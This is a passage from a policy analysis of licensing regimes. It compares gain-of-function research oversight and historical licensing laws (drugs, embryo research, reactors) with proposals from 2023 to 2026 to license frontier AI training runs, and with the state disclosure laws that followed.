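A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025. It had approved an earlier version by 8 to 1, but the full Senate never voted on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The current bill was still on the Senate calendar in spring 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

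Even if the bill passes, the board will have no control over private work. The molecular biologist Alina Chan wants a regulator that would cover private work too. In an essay for *The New York Times*, she called for binding standards set by "someone other than the researchers doing the work and the agencies paying for it". The Defender, published by a campaign group that opposes many vaccines, quoted the essay in *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*. Of the American proposals described here, Chan's comes closest to a licence in the strict sense.

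### Predicting the result of an experiment

Any reviewer of this research, whether at the NIH or on a new board, must predict the result of an experiment that scientists want to run because they do not know the result. Some critics of AI licensing see a similar difficulty in large training runs. The successive American rules have put the question in different ways:

| Rule | Germs covered | What reviewers must expect |
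|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 named germs and toxins | One of seven effects, "reasonably anticipated" |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More harm or airborne spread in mammals, "reasonably anticipated" |
| 2017 framework | Any germ likely to cause a human pandemic | An enhanced version, "reasonably anticipated" |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | A "substantial risk" of one of seven outcomes, with serious harm to society |

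The ferret experiments show how unreliable such a forecast can be. In 2006 CDC scientists combined H5N1 with a human flu virus, and the hybrids did not spread between ferrets. A reviewer who relied on that result would have expected Fouchier to fail too. His altered virus did spread through the air, but the result was only partly what people had feared, because none of the ferrets that caught it that way died.

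Reviewers have often judged a germ's danger by its relatives. In 2016 an NIH committee had to decide whether the pause covered a project by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The scientists planned to put spike proteins from newly found bat coronaviruses on another bat virus. EcoHealth argued that these viruses were only distantly related to SARS and would probably be less harmful. Committee members privately discussed whether the project needed stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions and let it through, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know based on released emails.

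In case the forecast was wrong, the NIH required the scientists to stop and tell the agency if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the parent virus. Some hybrids later grew much better in mice with human receptors, and one made the mice sicker. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, while EcoHealth said it had included the result in a 2018 progress report. The NIH also said these viruses were too distant from the COVID-19 virus to have become it. In January 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

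A stopping rule also needs to specify which virus the new one is compared with. In the Boston experiment, Omicron killed none of the mice, the original virus killed all of them, and the hybrid killed many but not all. The scientists could therefore describe the hybrid as a weakened form of the original virus, while critics could describe it as a deadlier form of Omicron.

Even when reviewers agree on what an experiment will produce, they have to estimate the chance that it escapes. Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that a year of work on a transmissible, virulent flu virus in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. At the higher figure, ten laboratories working for ten years would have almost a one in ten chance of starting one:

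1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.095

Fouchier replied that with his laboratory's precautions such an event would be expected only once in billions of years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100,000, mainly because Lipsitch and Inglesby used accident records from many laboratories, while Fouchier counted the full benefit of his own safeguards. When the NIH commissioned a formal study of the risks, the consultants found too little data on accidents to calculate absolute probabilities, so they compared the risks of altered germs with those of natural ones.

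Under the 2026 policy, research has "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This gives reviewers more guidance than "reasonably anticipated", but they still have to judge where "non-trivial" begins. A scientist who unexpectedly finds that an experiment may have produced a forbidden outcome must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The review body's audits check what scientists declare before the work starts, so they would not reveal whether anyone had concealed an unexpected result.

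## How long after a controversy a licensing law comes

Congress first required safety evidence for new drugs less than a year after the sulfanilamide deaths. Australia's Parliament passed a law to license genetic engineering 26 years after scientists first warned about it. The table compares these two cases with nine others from the previous sections. The last column counts calendar years from the event that made a practice controversial to the passage of a law, and then to the first licences.

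| Case | Practice began | Controversy | Voluntary body | Statute | First licences | Years to statute / licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, selling new drugs | Long before | 1937, sulfanilamide | None | 1938 | 1938 | 1 / 1 |
| US, testing new drugs on people | Long before | 1961, thalidomide | None | 1962 | 1963 | 1 / 2 |
| US, possessing dangerous germs | Long before | 2001, anthrax letters | None | 2002 | 2003 | 1 / 2 |
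| Britain, animal experiments | Long before | 1874, Magnan's dogs | None | 1876 | 1876 | 2 / 2 |
| Britain, reactors | 1947 | 1957, Windscale fire | None | 1959 | 1960 | 2 / 3 |
| Britain, dissection | Long before | 1828, Burke and Hare | None | 1832 | 1832 | 4 / 4 |
| Britain, human tissue | Long before | 1999, children's organs | None | 2004 | 2006 | 5 / 7 |
| Britain, medicines | Long before | 1961, thalidomide | 1963 | 1968 | 1971 | 7 / 10 |
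| Britain, IVF and embryo research | 1969 | 1978, first IVF birth | 1985 | 1990 | 1991 | 12 / 13 |
| Canada, assisted reproduction | Early 1980s | 1989, royal commission | None, but a moratorium in 1995 | 2004 | Never | 15 / never |
| Australia, gene technology | 1970s | 1974, scientists' letter | Advisory committee, 1970s | 2000 | 2001 | 26 / 27 |

The median wait for a statute is four years, but that figure depends on which event marks the start of each controversy. If the anatomy case starts with the London murder of 1831, and the Australian one with the arguments over genetically modified food in about 1998, the median falls to two years. The wait in the British embryo case would halve if the case started with the Warnock report in 1984, and would grow to 21 years if it started with the first laboratory fertilisations in 1969. According to *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation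 Research*, scientists worked on embryos before 1978 without regulation mainly because the work went unnoticed. Adding AI to the table would raise the same problem, because its controversy could start with the licensing proposals of 2023 or the incidents of 2026.

Eleven cases from four countries are too few for statistical analysis, and the countries' political systems differ. The three quickest laws were American, even though an American bill must pass both houses of Congress and usually needs the president's signature, while a British government with a majority can usually pass any bill it makes time for.

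### Victims, and bills already written

In the three cases that took a year, the public could see who had been hurt. The embryo and Canadian cases, which took 12 and 15 years, were largely about whether a practice was right. *Recalibrating Risk*, a 2014 talk by the Duke University law professor Wiener, lists an identified victim and an identified villain among the things that turn a crisis into a public outcry.

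Thalidomide complicates this explanation. The drug harmed far more children in Britain than in the United States, yet Congress passed a law within a year and Parliament took seven. The main difference was that Senator Kefauver already had a drug bill and had held three years of hearings. The other quick laws also built on earlier work. Ballentine writes that the parties had settled most of their arguments about a new drug law by 1937, when Congress stalled. The 2002 law on germs extended one from 1996, and the Anatomy Act revived a bill that had failed in 1829.

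Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, puts this kind of preparation first among the factors that separate significant reforms from cosmetic ones. The others include the scale of the harm, how close the public feels to it, and whether similar events follow. Balleisen also warns that the whole process often takes a decade or more, because officials have to work out what went wrong and then write and apply the rules.

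Congress could pass the 1938 Act quickly after the deaths because a bill was already pending. In the early 1930s the FDA wanted quality standards, a ban on false claims, factory inspections and control of advertising. Congress added the licensing requirement, under which sellers first had to show that a drug was safe, only in response to the deaths.

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, studied this Act using the papers of its Senate sponsor, Royal Copeland, and the records of the American Medical Association and congressional committees. They describe a familiar story in which a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public protests, and politicians respond. The competing theory, regulatory capture, holds that industries get the rules they want. They complained that scholars repeated the tragedy story without testing it,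 and argued that a law following a disaster does not by itself show how the disaster caused the law.

Moral disagreement does not always slow legislators down. The 1876 Act on animal experiments took two years, even though no person had been hurt and feelings ran high. In 1875 the rival bills from Cobbe's side and Darwin's both proposed to regulate experiments, so ministers could look for a middle position. By contrast, many opponents of embryo research believed that it killed a person, so no licence could satisfy them. Whether both sides would accept regulation therefore seems to matter more than whether they disagree morally, although Canada's delay had other causes too, including an election that ended the first bill.

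### Voluntary bodies and scientists who wanted a licence

Seven of the eleven statutes had no voluntary scheme before them. Parliament sometimes copied a voluntary scheme where one existed. The Medicines Act 1968 gave legal force to the two decisions that Britain's drug committee was already making. The HFEA was modelled less on the voluntary authority that preceded it, because both followed the Warnock report, but that earlier authority had tested Warnock's scheme on working clinics.

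All seven statutes that came without any voluntary arrangement took five years or less, while every statute that followed a voluntary body took at least seven. Voluntary bodies may slow legislation by making it seem less urgent. The recombinant DNA guidelines, for example, gave Congress a reason to wait in the 1970s. But a slow legislature also gives scientists a reason to set up a voluntary arrangement in the meantime. British ministers argued in 1963 that drug safety could not wait for a bill. According to *Regulating embryo models in the UK*, scientists writing a code for embryo models were again filling the time that new legislation would take. The table cannot separate the two effects, and both probably operated.

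British embryo researchers also had a more pressing motive, because Parliament was hostile to their work even before they had a particular bill to fight. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, a history of embryo testing, reports that most of the peers and MPs who spoke in debates on 31 October and 23 November 1984 firmly opposed embryo research. An advisory group then drafted a response to the Warnock report for the Medical Research Council to consider on 29 November. The draft defended the research and suggested setting up voluntary licensing jointly with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The Progress Educational Trust's history, *How did we get here*, dates the voluntary licensing authority's first meeting to three days before Enoch Powell's bill emerged, although the authority formally started in March 1985.

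The threat remained when ministers published their plan in 1987. *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now In Embryo*, an article in The Scientist at the time, estimated from earlier votes that about four in five MPs wanted embryos to have all the rights of a human being. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of clinic staff, describes the promise of a regulator as crucial to passing the 1990 Act, because it made research answerable to the public.

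Scientists have backed licensing for other reasons too. Anatomists wanted a legal supply of bodies. Many American molecular biologists accepted a mild federal bill in 1977 because they feared that each town would set its own rules, but they became less supportive as the danger began to look smaller. In each case, researchers compared the licence with what they expected to face without it. Their support helps to explain which kind of law passed, but explains less about when it passed. British embryo researchers wanted a statutory licence by the mid-1980s and still waited about five years.

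### Controversies that led to something else

The table leaves out every controversy that ended without a licensing law, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely one is to follow. The Tuskegee syphilis study is the most important omission. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama to see how the disease progressed. Its doctors did not tell the men their diagnosis, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. Peter Buxtun, a former employee, took the story to the Associated Press, which published it in July 1972.

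The case had identified victims and a government agency at fault, and Congress acted in two years. The National Research Act of 1974 required institutions that sought federal health research money to have review boards (local ethics committees), and set up a temporary commission to study the principles the boards should apply. It did not create a national regulator. Senator Edward Kennedy had wanted a national board to regulate human experiments, but he settled for rules from the health department. Three years later, he proposed a commission similar to that board for recombinant DNA. Federal funders had required committee review of human studies since 1966, so the local boards fitted the existing system.

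American fertility clinics got much lighter rules than British ones. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981, and patients later complained that clinics exaggerated their success rates. The Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act of 1992 required clinics to report their pregnancy rates to the government, which publishes them. The Act's only penalty for not reporting is being named on a published list. The Act also directed officials to write a model programme for certifying embryo laboratories, which states could choose whether to adopt.

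Funding partly explains the difference from Tuskegee. From 1980 the federal government funded no IVF research, because the ethics board that had to approve it no longer existed. Officials therefore could not attach conditions to grants, as the NIH had done with recombinant DNA. Opposition to abortion made Congress reluctant to fund the research, and Congress was just as reluctant to license it, because licensing would have meant approving it.

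A crisis can also change very little. In *Recalibrating risk*, the conclusion to the comparative volume *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as examples. They also cite an American programme against acid rain that arose without a preceding crisis. The licensing of American reactors is a similar case, because Congress required licences in 1954, before private companies had any reactors to run.

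The volume examines oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its editors chose cases in which some regulatory change followed because they wanted to learn how crises shape rules. The cases are useful for comparing responses, but, like the table, they don't show how likely a crisis is to lead to regulation. The editors' main finding is that responses vary with the kind of crisis and the institutions already in place. Wiener's list of possible responses includes more disclosure, private self-monitoring, tougher penalties and new agencies. The 1992 Act relied on disclosure, and the 1974 Act left most of the monitoring to the institutions themselves.

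### Are laws made after a crisis worse?

Some scholars of American finance think that legislating quickly produces bad law. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) summarises their case. The law professor Roberta Romano argues that Congress passes major financial laws after crises, when it knows little about what went wrong, and that campaigners use the moment to promote proposals they had already written. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals. Paul Mahoney and Stephen Bainbridge reach similar conclusions. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* adds that hasty changes tend to become entrenched.

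*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* answers Romano with histories of seven statutes, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief law of 2020. Crises prompted major laws, but so did close elections and a large bank merger. Proposals usually changed substantially before they passed, and the alliances behind them were temporary. This is good evidence against the idea that Congress simply enacts whatever plan is at hand, but seven financial laws provide little evidence about how legislatures handle research.

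Romano's second charge fits part of the 1962 drug law. The new requirement to prove that drugs were effective came from Kefauver's earlier campaign against the industry, and it would not have prevented the harm from thalidomide, which worked as a sedative and damaged unborn children. But Congress also tightened control of drug trials, which did address the way Merrell had handed out thalidomide before approval. The germ law of 2002 had a similar weakness, since the FBI's eventual suspect already worked with anthrax legally.

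Her first criticism, that legislators act before they know what happened, fits the research cases less well. By 1938 nobody doubted that the solvent in the sulfanilamide medicine had killed people. Slow deliberation also did not guarantee a better law. Canada spent 15 years on its Act, and the licensing scheme never took effect. Careful laws can become entrenched too, as with Britain's embryo Act, which took 12 years to pass and has had one substantial revision since.

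### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that waiting for better information about a technology makes it harder to control. While a technology is young, society can control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" because companies, workers and customers have come to depend on the technology (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

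The British embryo case shows how delay can help a practice survive. The Commons backed Powell's bill in 1985 but voted to allow embryo research in 1990. By then more patients had children through IVF, and some had joined the campaign for the research. The Spectator (1986) objected that experiments on embryos were becoming an accepted part of national life while Parliament failed to legislate. Supporters of the research can reply that MPs learned more about its benefits in those years. Both accounts are plausible, and under either one, a quick decision would probably have gone against the research.

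Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised decision-makers to keep options open and choose technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Justice Douglas made much the same point when he warned about the money already spent on the Fermi 1 reactor. Requiring a licence before construction avoids some of the pressure that such spending creates, but it makes the regulator decide when the least evidence is available. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology was established, with the people it affects taking part, though he never explained how to decide who they are.

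In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson tests Collingridge's dilemma against later experience. Collingridge treated nuclear power as one of his strongest cases, but Parson thinks its safety record is far better than critics in the 1970s expected. Regulators and operators could not predict every accident, so they built several layers of protection into a fairly small number of plants. Parson regards hazardous research as another partial exception. Nobody could reliably calculate the danger before the first recombinant DNA experiments, but a pause was possible because a few public funders paid for most of the work and the scientists knew one another.

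Parson interprets the fear that particle colliders on Long Island and near Geneva might set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth in the same way. Experts examined the risk, the experiments went ahead, and nothing happened. He concedes that this may have been luck rather than good judgement, since a harmless outcome cannot show how likely a disaster was. His explanation also depends on the field being small, close-knit and publicly funded. He places artificial intelligence in a harder category, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, because each name covers many different activities. Rules based on the name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work.

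## Proposals to license AI training, 2023 to mid-2025

Most people who proposed AI licences in 2023 tried to avoid the problem Parson describes by covering only the largest or most capable models. They were less clear about whether a company would need permission to train such a model or only to release it.

### Altman's agency and the Senate framework

At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that he thought the agency could be American or global. Gorrell's *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing* reports that the licence would ideally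 apply to companies such as Google and OpenAI but not to smaller open-source developers.

British embryo researchers wanted a licence in the 1980s because Parliament was close to banning their work. Altman faced no bill to ban his company's work, though an open letter two months earlier had called for a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

The phrase "any effort" could include a training run, but the conditions Altman suggested mostly concerned release. In written answers to senators, Altman (2023) said licensees might have to assess risks before deploying a model and adopt strong security and safeguards. He left open how to define the models covered and how to avoid burdening small firms. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI also called for an international authority to inspect and audit systems above a certain level of capability, according to the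 law firm Pillsbury.

In July, Anderljung and colleagues argued for the idea more fully. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to the paper, though not every contributor endorsed every claim. The paper proposed a licence for releasing a frontier model widely, and possibly another for developing one. A developer would get and keep the release licence by showing that it met set safety standards.

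They wanted governments to write those standards and hire experts first, because a regulator that knows less than the companies tends to defer to them. They also cited American polls in which 52%, and later 70%, of respondents supported government approval of certain AI systems before release.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework in September 2023. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models "(e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest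 rules.

The framework would have licensed companies, but it did not specify whether they would have to wait for approval before each training run, and it used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably. It also named GPT-4, which was already on sale, whereas Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be excessive for the models of that time. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that a licensing law would first have to define its key terms.

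Blumenthal opened a hearing that month by promising that "there will be regulation", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. The legal blog Inside Privacy reported that he hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, but Congress never enacted the framework. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed that developers notify the government before a large training run and obtain a licence before release. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025.

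### Designs that begin before training

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes the most detailed scheme for approving a training run. It adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new aircraft designs, with a hypothetical Federal AI Administration as the regulator. The scheme covers models that a company plans to train with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. The agency could also require approval for a slightly smaller project or one with an unusual design.

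A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts would oversee each project. Before training, the developer would have to submit an application with five parts:

1. a full description of the model, its training data and its planned uses
2. a timetable for each stage of training, with the amount of compute
3. forecasts of what the model will be able to do at several points during the run
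4. safety measures strong enough for abilities somewhat beyond those forecast
5. proof that the data centres can resist theft by the kind of attacker the model would attract

The third part extends the scheme beyond the developer's buildings and staff to the training run itself. Suppose a developer plans the 30-day run calculated earlier, which just exceeds the threshold. It forecasts that the model will solve 30% to 40% of a set of programming problems after ten days, but the model solves 60%. The developer must revise its later forecasts, and if the new ones include much more advanced abilities, it must strengthen its security. The board can halt the run if it would not have authorised training based on the new forecasts.

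This gives developers a reason to forecast honestly, because a forecast that is too high leads to unnecessary security costs and one that is too low risks a pause. The NIH used a similar stopping rule for the hybrid bat viruses but relied on the scientists to report their own results. *Certified Safe* adds inspections during training, though it accepts that a company might falsify its data or secretly use an unapproved model internally.

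During training, the developer and the agency agree on what the finished model must demonstrate before release. Aircraft rules can be very exact. One, for example, requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Nobody has a similarly exact set of requirements for AI, and *Certified Safe* treats this as perhaps the most troubling obstacle to its scheme. It therefore calls for urgent work on better model tests, and suggests that a first version of the law might require approval only before release.

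The campaign group ControlAI wants permanent regulators in both Britain and the United States. Its American brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, and ControlAI's British brief propose the same three licences:

- A training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. The applicant must present plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous.
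- A compute licence for cloud companies and data centres with a capacity above 10^17 FLOP per second. Holders must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence for developers who build products on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the product adds no significant abilities.

The compute licence covers far smaller operations than the training licence. A data centre at the limit would need about 100 chips of the speed assumed earlier, and even at full speed it would take years to train a model that needed a training licence:

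10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP per second = 10^8 seconds ≈ 3.2 years

The low limit makes it harder to spread a large run across many small sites, but it would also cover many data centres that no frontier developer uses. Beyond licensing, the briefs propose banning some systems outright, including AI that surpasses humans at general tasks and AI that improves other AI. The second ban would need a careful definition, because developers already used AI to help write their software.

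A one-page flow chart in *AI Regulation*, by Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sorts training runs by expected danger. Under this scheme, a company would need a licence from a national regulator or approval from a recognised peer-review process to train a high-risk model. Training a very-high-risk model would be a serious crime. Companies that sell computing power would have to turn away developers on a sanctions list, and the police or security services would look for unlicensed runs.

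A developer with permission starts with a small version of the model, which outside evaluators test. It then trains progressively larger versions, and must stop and alert the regulator if dangerous behaviour appears. After release, the developer keeps exclusive control of the model for some years, much as a drug company does under a patent. An audit then determines whether the model may be published openly or should be taken over by a public body. Avin marked the necessary licensing laws as "not started".

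The six proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | A "certain scale of capabilities" | Risk assessments, security and safeguards | A new American or global agency | Loss of the licence |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide release, and possibly development, of a frontier model | Compliance with safety standards | A government regulator | Loss of the licence, with fines as a further option |
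| Blumenthal and Hawley | Developing a general-purpose model like GPT-4, or one for high-risk uses | Programmes for risk, testing, data and incidents | An independent oversight body | None specified for unlicensed work; lawsuits over harm |
| *Certified Safe* | A planned run above 10^26 FLOP | The five-part application | A board within a federal agency | A halt to training; delayed approval for missed deadlines |
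| ControlAI | A run above 10^25 FLOP, with separate triggers for data centres and products | Plans for reducing risk and shutting systems down | A bipartisan commission in the United States, a statutory regulator in Britain | A shutdown order |
| Avin | High expected risk | Permission, then outside tests at each step | A national regulator or peer reviewers | A ban on unlicensed training; prosecution for very-high-risk models |

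Only Avin would make training a crime in some cases, as British law does for embryo research. A shutdown order or a lost licence would hurt a company with something to lose, but would matter less to one that had trained a model secretly and already copied it.

### Harding's case for a Warnock commission

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, recommends starting with a commission instead of a licence. Her book *AI Needs You* (2024) presents the Warnock Committee as proof that a democracy can set limits on a new science without stifling it. The committee included both scientists and non-scientists, and Harding argues that its firm 14-day limit reassured the public and helped scientists and investors by making clear what the law allowed. She wants the same breadth of opinion in decisions about AI, which she thinks technology companies should not make alone.

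The embryo case supports Harding's argument on public trust, since the limit lasted for decades. It supports her less on speed, since eight years passed between the Warnock committee's appointment and the Act. The committee could also tie its limit to a biological change, the appearance of the primitive streak. An AI commission could set its limit at an amount of compute, which officials can count, but no known change in a model happens at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Harding's argument is therefore strongest for deciding which risks the public will accept. A commission like Warnock's might well conclude that companies need no licence to train models.

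### Private regulators and rules for whole companies

The policy analyst Dean Ball accepts that frontier AI needs oversight but doubts that a government agency should provide it. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a government commission that would license private regulators. An AI developer could choose one of these regulators, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

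To discourage companies from choosing the most lenient regulator, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every company the regulator had certified would then lose its legal protection.

Ball's main objection to a central agency is that it would give lawyers, teachers, media companies and the many other professionals whose income AI threatens a single place to lobby for restrictions. He also notes that Congress has underfunded the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, despite support from both parties. He argues that competing private bodies could find better methods of oversight, including the use of AI.

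Ball's plan deals better with harms caused by customers than with dangers that arise during training. A company that never releases a model has no customers to misuse it, so the legal protection gives it little reason to join. The plan leaves developers liable for harm from their own internal use, but as with Marlow's virus, a lawsuit comes after the damage. British drug companies obeyed their voluntary committee in the 1960s partly because they expected a law if they refused. Ball's plan instead offers legal protection as a reward, and a developer that doesn't want it may train any model it likes.

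A second paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, supports rules to prevent harm in advance but would apply them to large developers rather than to particular models. For example, the rules could cover a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Such models perform better when they have more time to work on an answer, which a training compute threshold does not count. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed runs and the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

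A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. Rules for the whole company could also cover risks that do not depend on any one model, such as theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee.

These are strong arguments against a licence that depends only on compute, such as ControlAI's training licence. *Certified Safe* partly answers them by letting the agency call in unusual projects below its threshold. But Ball and Ramakrishnan do not reject licensing. They describe possible duties ranging from disclosure to the site licences and constant inspection of nuclear plants, and take no position on which to choose, though they consider some form of disclosure prudent. They also admit their approach would miss small developers if dangerous abilities became cheap and widespread.

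### A gift to incumbents, or a threat to open models

Opponents of any licence argued that it would protect the companies that asked for it. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified beside Altman in May 2023, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who testified with her (Hendrix, 2023, in *Transcript*), supported an agency. That September IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, urged Congress not to create a licensing regime, which the company said would favour large, wealthy firms and limit competition.

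Others feared that licensing would stop developers from releasing models whose weights anyone can download. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, responded to Anderljung and colleagues in a July 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee how people will use it. He argued that requiring such a guarantee would in practice forbid open release and leave the most powerful models to a few companies and governments. He thought this concentration of power was the greater danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would end open AI research.

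Anderljung and colleagues had conceded part of the first criticism, writing that regulation can increase the power of established companies and suggesting subsidies to help smaller ones comply. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also have exempted almost all developers in 2023, because few organisations could afford such a run. The problem would grow as chips became cheaper and a fixed threshold covered more firms.

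The objection about open models is harder to answer. A regulator can suspend a drug trial or shut a reactor, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. An open developer therefore could not satisfy any licence whose conditions continue after release. Avin's proposed delay before public release is one compromise, though it would still prevent developers from publishing their newest high-risk models.

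### From licences to disclosure

*Certified Safe* lists Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the public supporters of approval regulation in 2023. That year Microsoft also supported licensing developers of highly capable models and the data centres that ran them. Anthropic proposed a lighter requirement, that companies report large training runs to the government in advance.

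Some supporters soon had doubts. In June 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* that he was increasingly at odds with proposals to require a licence to develop AI. He cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's apparent effect on reactor construction as a warning. That summer, *From Principles to Rules*, by Anderljung and several co-authors, argued that governments should begin with broad safety principles, supervise companies closely, and write detailed rules as they learned more.

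Altman's change of position was the most public. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate with executives from Microsoft and two suppliers of computing power, and said that requiring government approval of models in advance would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that he instead asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

He was rejecting approval before release, as thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* makes clear. That does not strictly rule out a licence for companies or for training runs, but anyone who objects to approval before release because it causes delay would probably object to approval before training too.

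Politics had changed between the two hearings. Republicans now controlled the White House and Congress, and President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's executive order, which had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model in January 2025, and senators now asked mostly about staying ahead of China. One guess published on thezvi's blog was that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the political mood.

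His reversal weakens the claim that licensing would have benefited OpenAI, because a company rarely gives up an advantage so easily. But the advantage may have disappeared once the strongest new competitors were foreign companies that an American licence would not bind.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, but not to get permission before training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

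The next proposals were less demanding. In June 2025 Amodei called in *The New York Times* for a national transparency standard, while opposing a plan in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to drop that plan. Six days later Anthropic published its own proposal, under which the largest developers would have to disclose how they assess and reduce severe risks, publish summaries of their tests and protect whistleblowers. California enacted similar requirements in September, after Anthropic endorsed the bill.

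Several people behind these proposals have since moved into government or independent oversight of AI. Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI when she helped write the 2023 paper with Anderljung, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the paper from OpenAI, left the company and founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers. Ball joined the White House science office in 2025, helped draft the administration's AI plan, and left that August.

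## AI laws, bills and government reviews, September 2025 to December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no law in force requires developers to get permission for a training run because of its size. Three US states have enacted the disclosure proposals of 2025, the EU requires developers to notify officials, and China reviews some projects and public services in advance. The US government has no licensing law for AI models, but in 2026 it restricted the release of models from two companies, and critics argue that its reviews now work like a licence.

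### What the laws in force require

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models. The law also requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers, but it does not require them to get official approval before training a model.

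New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In mid-September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up work on a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

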